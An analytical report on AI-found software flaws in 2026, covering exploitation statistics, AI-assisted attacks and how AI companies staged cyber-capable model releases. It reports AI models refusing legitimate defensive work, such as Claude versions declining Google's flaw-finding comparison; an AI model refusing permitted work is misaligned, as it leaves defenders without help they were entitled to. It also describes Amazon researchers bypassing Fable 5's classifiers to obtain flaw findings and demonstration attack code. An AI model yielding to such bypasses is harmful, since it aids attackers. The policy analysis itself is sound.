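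### What a stable 1.4% would mean

VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Cornelißen reports that, according to VulnCheck, the exploited share remained stable at about 1.4%. The share had earlier fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to Garrity, to 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

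If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited also doubles, from 700 to 1,400. But the share may not have stayed at 1.4% until November. Zero Day Clock, a public site that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, including VulnCheck's, counted 674 new entries in the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month. Reaching 1,400 by mid-November would have required about 300 a month from September. The 1.4% seems more likely to have been VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year.

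VulnCheck calculates the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws of any age that have new evidence of an attack by the number of flaws published in the same period, so it is also not the chance that attackers will use a given new flaw. Zero Day Clock never divides one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so more flaws are recorded even if no more are discovered. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes the rise to both changes in reporting and AI. If the additional records are mostly minor flaws, the exploited share will fall even when attackers are just as active.

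### Whether attackers use the flaws AI finds

Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That is close to the rate for new flaws in general. Of roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. At that rate, they would have used two or three of the 442. The 1.4% rate would mean about six, but it is a less fair comparison because it includes attacks on old flaws, and most of Anthropic's are new.

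Garrity also combined his list with one from a Berkeley research project and found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws (1.3%). He concluded that attackers are no more likely to use AI-found flaws than others. At the 0.6% benchmark rate, they would have used about six, so AI-found flaws may be more likely than average to be used. But some of these flaws had probably been public for much longer than a month, which would also raise the number.

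Google's researchers found that half of the flaws AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The risk ratings don't fully support Markovic's headline. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws Medium Risk, compared with 28% of the others, but the share above Medium was about 3% in both groups. So AI discovery doesn't obviously explain why attackers used so many more High Risk flaws. The data are also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE.

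One AI-found flaw did lead quickly to attacks. Hacktron AI's agent found that anyone could run commands on BeyondTrust's remote-access software without logging in. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure in February 2026, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week five more groups were using it. This is the outcome Rescorla feared, though nobody knows whether these attackers would have found the flaw themselves.

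Attackers have also used AI to find new flaws. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a criminal group had found a way around two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. The exploit's code contained a severity score that the AI had made up. The group planned a mass attack, but its own mistakes probably interfered, and the vendor has since released a patch.

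### How patches and public clues reveal a flaw

Attackers can learn of a flaw without searching for it, because open-source developers do much of their work in public. A fix may appear in the public code days before the release that contains it. A new test may show which input triggered the flaw, and an unexplained rush to prepare a release suggests that something serious is coming. These clues were always public, but few people had time to follow every change in thousands of projects. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, which makes private disclosure periods less effective.

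Keeping a flaw private until it is patched is useful only if attackers don't learn of it in the meantime. If they can infer it from public code, a 90-day private period may give them weeks when they know about the flaw and most users don't. In that case a shorter period is safer, if maintainers can still write a correct patch in time.

After a patch is released, how quickly the owner installs it matters more. The hospital in the earlier example took 32 days to install its update. If an attacker needed four days to build an exploit from the patch, the hospital would be exposed for 28 days, even if nobody had known of the flaw before the release. Finishing the patch sooner would only move those 28 days to an earlier date. Project Zero's 30-day wait after a fix also gives less protection when attackers can work out the details from the patch.

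Madhavapeddy calls for faster patches and releases. Maintainers could also keep a fix out of the public code until the day of its release, but then fewer people could check it. For less severe flaws, curl's maintainers chose to add fixes to the public code before release day.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

British officials saw little sign of a wave of attacks at first. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This had changed little by 3 November, when Martin (2026) covered the annual report of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

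Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes software that lets AI agents carry out an attack, much of it originally built for authorised security tests. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The best known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

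Japan's figures suggest a much sharper increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. October's daily rate was therefore about eight times the spring rate. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

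The overall size of the rise is hard to estimate. The NCSC published no count. The Japanese total counts reports, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file separate reports. Observers think AI played a part in many of the Japanese breaches, but the total doesn't separate those from the rest.

The NCSC's reports in November are also less contradictory than they look, because attacks could rise while the number of exploited flaws barely changed. For example, an attacker who uses an AI agent to find a forgotten password carries out an AI-assisted attack without exploiting any software flaw.

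### New flaws, old flaws and other methods

Newly discovered flaws seem to have played a small part in the attacks the NCSC saw. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected API, an interface through which programs exchange data. AI agents found such weaknesses in minutes, tried every possibility and cost little to run. The AI models that entered real companies' systems during security tests in the summer mostly used similar methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

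Attackers also still try to exploit old flaws. In the first week of September, decoy machines recorded attempts to use flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Zero Day Clock. Patches for flaws of that age in widely used products have usually existed for years, so these attempts succeed only where owners haven't installed them. Organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to patch even flaws known to be under attack, so attackers have plenty of targets without finding new flaws. Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers in 2025 relied more on proven methods than on novel exploits and zero-days.

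The PHP attacks in October are the clearest case that autumn of attackers using a newly found flaw. But no agency has published a breakdown of the autumn attacks by method, so the number of similar cases is unknown.

Most of the visible rise in attacks probably came from AI agents using weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. If so, faster patches for newly discovered flaws would have prevented only a few of these attacks, far fewer than installing existing patches, removing forgotten keys and protecting exposed systems. The backlog of AI-found flaws is still dangerous, because the same agents could use those flaws once attackers learn of them.

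### Undetected attacks, delays and the missing comparison

Catalogues include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of Garrity's 495 flaws, but CISA's catalogue included only 12 of them. Defenders often learn that a flaw exists because attackers are already using it, as with 56.4% of the 2025 flaws in VulnCheck's ransomware data. If an attacker found a zero-day with AI and used it sparingly, the flaw might not appear in any catalogue for years.

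Better monitoring and more reporting can also make exploitation seem to grow faster than it does. Garrity links much of the increase since 2024 to security companies that began recording large numbers of flaws in WordPress plugins, small add-ons for the popular website software. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure damage, since an exploited flaw in one obscure plugin counts as much as one in software that thousands of hospitals use.

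The figures for 2026 will probably rise because some evidence arrives late. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns in its zero-day report for 2025 that its counts change as investigators discover past incidents. In the September study, about a third of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been public for two months or less when the data ended. The median delay in Garrity's data was 80 days, so many attacks on those flaws may not have happened or come to light yet. The count of two exploited flaws credited to Anthropic may also rise because of this delay, and attackers have not yet studied the patches for flaws that are still private.

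Even complete data would not show how many attacks AI discovery caused. Rapid7 (2026) reported in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that the number of exploited high- and critical-severity flaws had more than doubled in a year. Some of the later growth may be a continuation of that trend. AI may also have prevented attacks that no catalogue can record, for example by helping Mozilla fix flaws in Firefox before anyone exploited them.

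Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing attacks on software that defenders scanned with AI in the spring and attacks on similar software that they did not scan until the autumn. The comparison would have to account for how defenders chose what to scan first. They probably started with the programs that attackers most wanted to break into, so those programs might suffer more attacks even if the scans had made them safer.

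## How AI companies can order their releases

An AI company decides who gets a new model first and what the model will do for them, though it can't install patches for organizations such as hospitals. If defenders get the model before attackers have anything similar, they can use the head start to fix flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all staged their releases in 2026 for this reason. They differed in how many people they gave early access and how much they relied on safeguards instead of delay.

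### Earlier arguments for unequal access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues that developers should let people use powerful models through a service the developer controls, instead of handing out copies. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a user. It loses this control once people have their own copies, because they can retrain a copy to stop refusing.

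*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee and colleagues, 2025) applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity. It proposed differential access, or giving defenders more access to AI abilities than other people get. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones and reserve the most dangerous for a few approved defenders.

Both proposals work only until somebody releases an equally capable model without restrictions. A company that restricts a model therefore needs to know how long it has and what defenders can get done in that time.

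### Who got which model in 2026

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | about 50 partners |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | thousands of developers |
| 7 May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | everyone, with safeguards |
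| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's partners |
| 21 July | Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (announced) | governments and trusted partners |
| 21 August | Claude Mythos 5, scan results only | business customers of Claude Security |
| 2 September | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | over 650 partners |
| 3 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | selected organisations, and paying customers soon after |
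| 6 October | Claude Mythos 5.1 | security professionals who pass a check |
| 4 November | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | anyone, as a download |

Anthropic began with the tightest limits. The first members of Project Glasswing included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic let them use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source software for flaws and to stage attacks on their own systems, and it offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

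A week later the company released the model but restricted some of its uses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

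Since October, people have been able to apply for fewer restrictions through a scheme with published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | responding to attacks, checking reported flaws | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
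| Red Team | authorised test attacks, writing exploits | organisations | 75 | two weeks |
| Specialized | authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

All three tiers require a second proof of identity at login. For the upper two, an organisation must also carry out background checks, control its staff's devices and limit outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government and is moving Glasswing members into it.

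OpenAI gave more people access from the start. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* contrasts the thousands of developers who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber with the few companies that had Mythos Preview. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes OpenAI's wider defence programme, launched in May, as more open but still carefully restricted. OpenAI calls its checks on users Trusted Access for Cyber.

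OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working attack on the flaw. For a user with Trusted Access, it writes the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It still declines to attack a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that for the few users whose authorised work requires it.

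OpenAI became more cautious with Astra. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get the model "in the coming days". At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

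A gap of a few days gives defenders no time to fix anything, so this release relied almost entirely on safeguards. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has separate classifiers to catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

Google started with a repair tool, CodeMender, an agent that writes security patches (Google DeepMind, 2025). It had already contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in the six months before it was introduced. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) then announced a model trained to find and patch flaws, which partners would use through CodeMender. Google's Big Sleep team, which uses AI to look for flaws, tested the model on complex programs such as Chrome and Safari, and it did much better than the ordinary versions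 of the model.

By September Google had named its scheme the Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026) argues in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems. Under the rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only a partner's internal security teams may use the restricted model, and the partner can't share or resell access. Other Google Cloud customers can run CodeMender with public models.

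Moonshot, a Chinese company, can't supervise people who download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

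### The US order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

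Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. This account comes from the company the order affected, and the government has published little of its own reasoning.

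The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls four days later, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that public access would return after an 18-day interruption. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique over 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

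The order kept defenders from using Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. Defenders could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws in Amazon's report, so the suspension probably did little to keep attackers from finding those flaws.

Anthropic has since promised to let the government test major new models and their safeguards before a broad release. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. One proposed criterion is how much the jailbreak adds to what people can do with existing tools, and the Amazon finding would score low on it.

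### How long a head start must be

A flaw stops being useful to attackers only when defenders have found and checked it, the maintainers have released a fix and the owners have installed it. For a given flaw, the head start must therefore be at least

H = f + r + i

Here f is the time to find and check the flaw, r is the time from the report to the released fix, and i is the time to install it. If the maintainers take the customary 90 days and the owners take Verizon's median of 43 days, r + i is 133 days.

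On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Six months, or about 183 days, would leave defenders 50 days to find and check a flaw, and twelve months would leave them 232 days.

Open-weight models trail closed ones on security benchmarks by about eight months. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, that lag would end on 7 December 2026, within a week of the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast. Groups that got access later have had less time:

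| Group | Access from | Days until 7 December | Days left to find and check a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partners | 7 April | 244 | 111 |
| June partners | 2 June | 188 | 55 |
| Claude Security customers | 21 August | 108 | 25 too few |
| Professionals admitted in October | 6 October | 62 | 71 too few |

The first partners had a little more time than the table shows, because many had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. The August customers may also have had enough time to fix flaws in their own online services, where a company can install the fix itself. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender* quotes a Google estimate that developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. But if one of these customers found a flaw in an open-source library, 108 days would usually be too short.

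An eight-month lag on benchmarks might not give defenders eight months of safety. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in April in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. By that estimate, the June partners had 127 days, slightly fewer than the 133 they needed even for flaws they found on the first day. OpenAI's Astra reached the "critical" level only three months after Anthropic's forecast. A rival's model doesn't end the head start if its safeguards keep attackers from using it, but it is another model that somebody could steal or misuse.

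Some owners also take much longer than the 43-day median. Installation can take six months for desktop software in large companies. With a 90-day disclosure period, the total is then about 273 days, a month longer than the eight-month head start. The head start can therefore protect typical owners but not the slowest ones.

Maintainers with a long queue need even more time. In November, 4,458 Anthropic reports had no known patch. Clearing them within eight months would take about 127 patches a week, more than five times the actual pace. Even if only about 1,600 of them need a security patch, the pace would have to double. For projects with long queues, extra repair capacity would help more than a few more months of restricted access.

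### Defenders first, and results before open access

OpenAI has described one case in which defenders clearly acted before attackers. While testing GPT-5.5 for safety, its staff found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest where researchers win prizes for breaking into software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the patch led five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox to withdraw, and that nobody broke into the browser. If all five had relied on the same flaw, this would be a striking example of skilled people finding the same flaw. But the update may have contained other fixes that blocked some of their attacks.

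A company can also give people a model's findings without giving them the model. Mythos 5 now finds flaws and suggests fixes for Claude Security customers, but they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic is also building the model into other companies' security products in this way.

This design has two weaknesses. First, Claude Security is for scanning code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository. An attacker with a business account might therefore get a list of the project's flaws unless Anthropic checks where the code came from, and the August announcement does not state whether it does. Second, Mythos 5 finds the flaws, but customers who want help putting a fix in place have to use whatever model they already have, which is usually weaker. The product may therefore widen the skill gap between finding flaws and fixing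 them.

The companies report large numbers of fixes from such products. Customers used Claude Security to patch at least 2,100 flaws in three weeks, all found in scans by the public Opus 4.8, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives much larger totals for Codex Security, the company's scanner. By June, people had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had classified at least 500,000 more as fixed. OpenAI did not publish how many findings were still open or how many of the fixed flaws an attacker could have used.

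### Reports that maintainers can handle

If maintainers are the slowest part of the process, AI companies can do more of the work before sending a report. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched in June with Trail of Bits, engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity rating and write a patch. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and when to publish the details. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 other reports across 19 projects in the first week. Checked patches can still wait a long time, as the firm's 23% acceptance rate shows.

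Google has added patches to the bug reports it already produces through OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender now looks for the cause and writes a fix. The system then rebuilds the program, tries to reproduce the crash and runs the project's tests. During the trial period, a Google engineer also reads the patch. Projects that ban AI-written code don't receive these patches. Starting from a fuzzer's crash avoids most false alarms, but TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* notes that Google has not published how many of CodeMender's patches maintainers accept or how many break something.

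A finder can also send reports only as fast as a project can fix the flaws. Suppose a model finds 30 flaws in the image library from the earlier example, and its two maintainers can fix four a month. If all 30 reports arrive at once, the maintainers will have fixed about 12 when the 90-day deadline passes, and the finder will publish the other 18 before they are fixed. If the finder instead reports the four most serious remaining flaws each month, the maintainers can fix every flaw before its deadline.

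Pacing doesn't make the repairs faster, though. The last fix would still arrive after seven and a half months, nearly the whole eight-month lag. If tested patches let the maintainers fix eight flaws a month, they would finish in under four months. Pacing therefore works best with help on the repairs.

Most of Anthropic's support consists of credits for running its models. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) therefore objects that the company's $35 million August fund for open-source security helps only projects that already have people to use the credits. In cash, $35 million would pay 175 engineers for a year, assuming each costs $200,000.

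Some existing programmes pay for people's time. Projects that join Patch the Planet get a Trail of Bits engineer for a week. Google's charitable arm has given $36 million to 35 clinics that provide free security help to over 1,250 hospitals, school districts and public utilities, or about $29,000 per organisation. Clinics like these could shorten installation times, but Google has not published figures showing whether they have.

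### Release tied to fixes instead of a date

A developer could also keep a model restricted until defenders have fixed enough of the flaws it finds, for example until owners have installed fixes for 80% of the serious flaws found while it was restricted. This would tie the release to a drop in risk, whereas a fixed date might arrive while most of the flaws are still open.

None of the 2026 releases followed such a rule. Anthropic and OpenAI made wider access depend on whether their safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic released Fable 5 when maintainers had patched only about 6% of its reported findings. By November the share was only 12%, so a strict rule would have kept the model from the public all that time, including many people who wanted it for ordinary work.

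The rule would also need a time limit, because further delay no longer keeps the ability from attackers once they can download an equally capable model. A developer could meet the target by searching for fewer flaws or leaving the hard ones unreported. An outside group could reduce this risk by choosing which programs to scan and counting the fixes. The rule would be less of a burden if it applied only to the model's ability to write exploits and let people use the rest of the model in the meantime.

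### Which choices have outcome data

| Choice | Who has tried it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | counts of flaws found and fixed, and the Firefox case |
| Scan-and-patch product | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | the companies' own fix counts, mostly without totals for open flaws |
| Tested patches | OpenAI with Trail of Bits, Google | a 23% acceptance rate at Trail of Bits, none published by Google |
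| Paced reports | Anthropic, when maintainers asked | no measured effect on repair times |
| Money for triage | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | amounts spent or promised, but no repair times |
| Release tied to fix rates | none of these companies | none, a proposal only |

Even the release choices with data have no comparison group. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws with early access to Mythos Preview, but it might have fixed them just as fast if everyone had received the model on the same day. Attackers would then have had the model during the repairs too. The number of fixes shows that defenders used their head start, but not how many attacks it prevented.

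Anthropic has more applicants for its Red Team tier than it can review on time. If it admitted equally qualified organisations in random order, researchers could test whether earlier access helps by comparing how quickly the early and late groups fixed their flaws.

### Objections to restricted release

Restricting a model achieves little if cheaper models find the same flaws, and Google's own test suggests that they often do. The test gave the models the same number of runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Google's restricted model found 55 confirmed problems. Two ordinary models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, together found 45 of these (82%).

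Restricted models have a clearer advantage in building attacks. On a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded 39.5% of the time and the ordinary GPT-5.5 about 26%. This gap supports restricting exploit writing more tightly than flaw finding. Defenders shouldn't wait for a restricted model before they start searching, because attackers can already find many of the same flaws.

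Access can also leak to attackers. Mythos Preview became public knowledge two weeks before its launch because Anthropic had misconfigured a website system, and Platformer warned that the model would now be a bigger target for thieves. Every new partner adds some risk. If each partner had a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak in eight months would be 33% with 50 partners and 80% with 200.

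A leaked account does less damage than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can close the account when it notices the misuse. Short-lived keys, limits on the number of users and stored records make misuse easier to notice or stop. None of these measures helps if somebody steals the model, so a restricted release also depends on how well the developer protects its computers.

Early access programmes may leave out small organisations. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. About 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number, had Mythos Preview at the time. Those partners make software for everyone else, so a patch from Microsoft also protects a village school. This helps organisations that only use software, which mainly need help installing patches, more than it helps the two volunteers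 who maintain the image library. Individual maintainers could not apply for the lowest tier of access to Mythos models until October, when little of the head start remained.

The developer also decides which companies gain an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the model can offer customers something that its competitors can't. The published tiers make the choice less arbitrary, but Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. The US government's role in the top tier may also worry foreign companies, especially after the June order. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That would address much of the concern,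 but AI companies still decide who gets access.

Delaying a model's release withholds a tool for fixing flaws as well as for exploiting them. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits would block some legitimate work to fix flaws. Safeguards can also block defensive work. When Google wanted to compare its model with newer versions of Claude on finding flaws in new Chrome code, those versions refused the task.

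The companies reply that anyone can use their public models to patch known flaws. But a programmer often needs a working attack to check that a patch works, and in OpenAI's React example the ordinary model refused to write one. Restrictions on exploits therefore make it harder to check patches, which is already the weakest part of AI repair. A developer could avoid this problem with a closed tool that attacks the patched program and reports only whether the patch worked. OSS-Fuzz already does something similar when it tries to reproduce a crash with CodeMender's patch applied before sending the patch to the maintainers.
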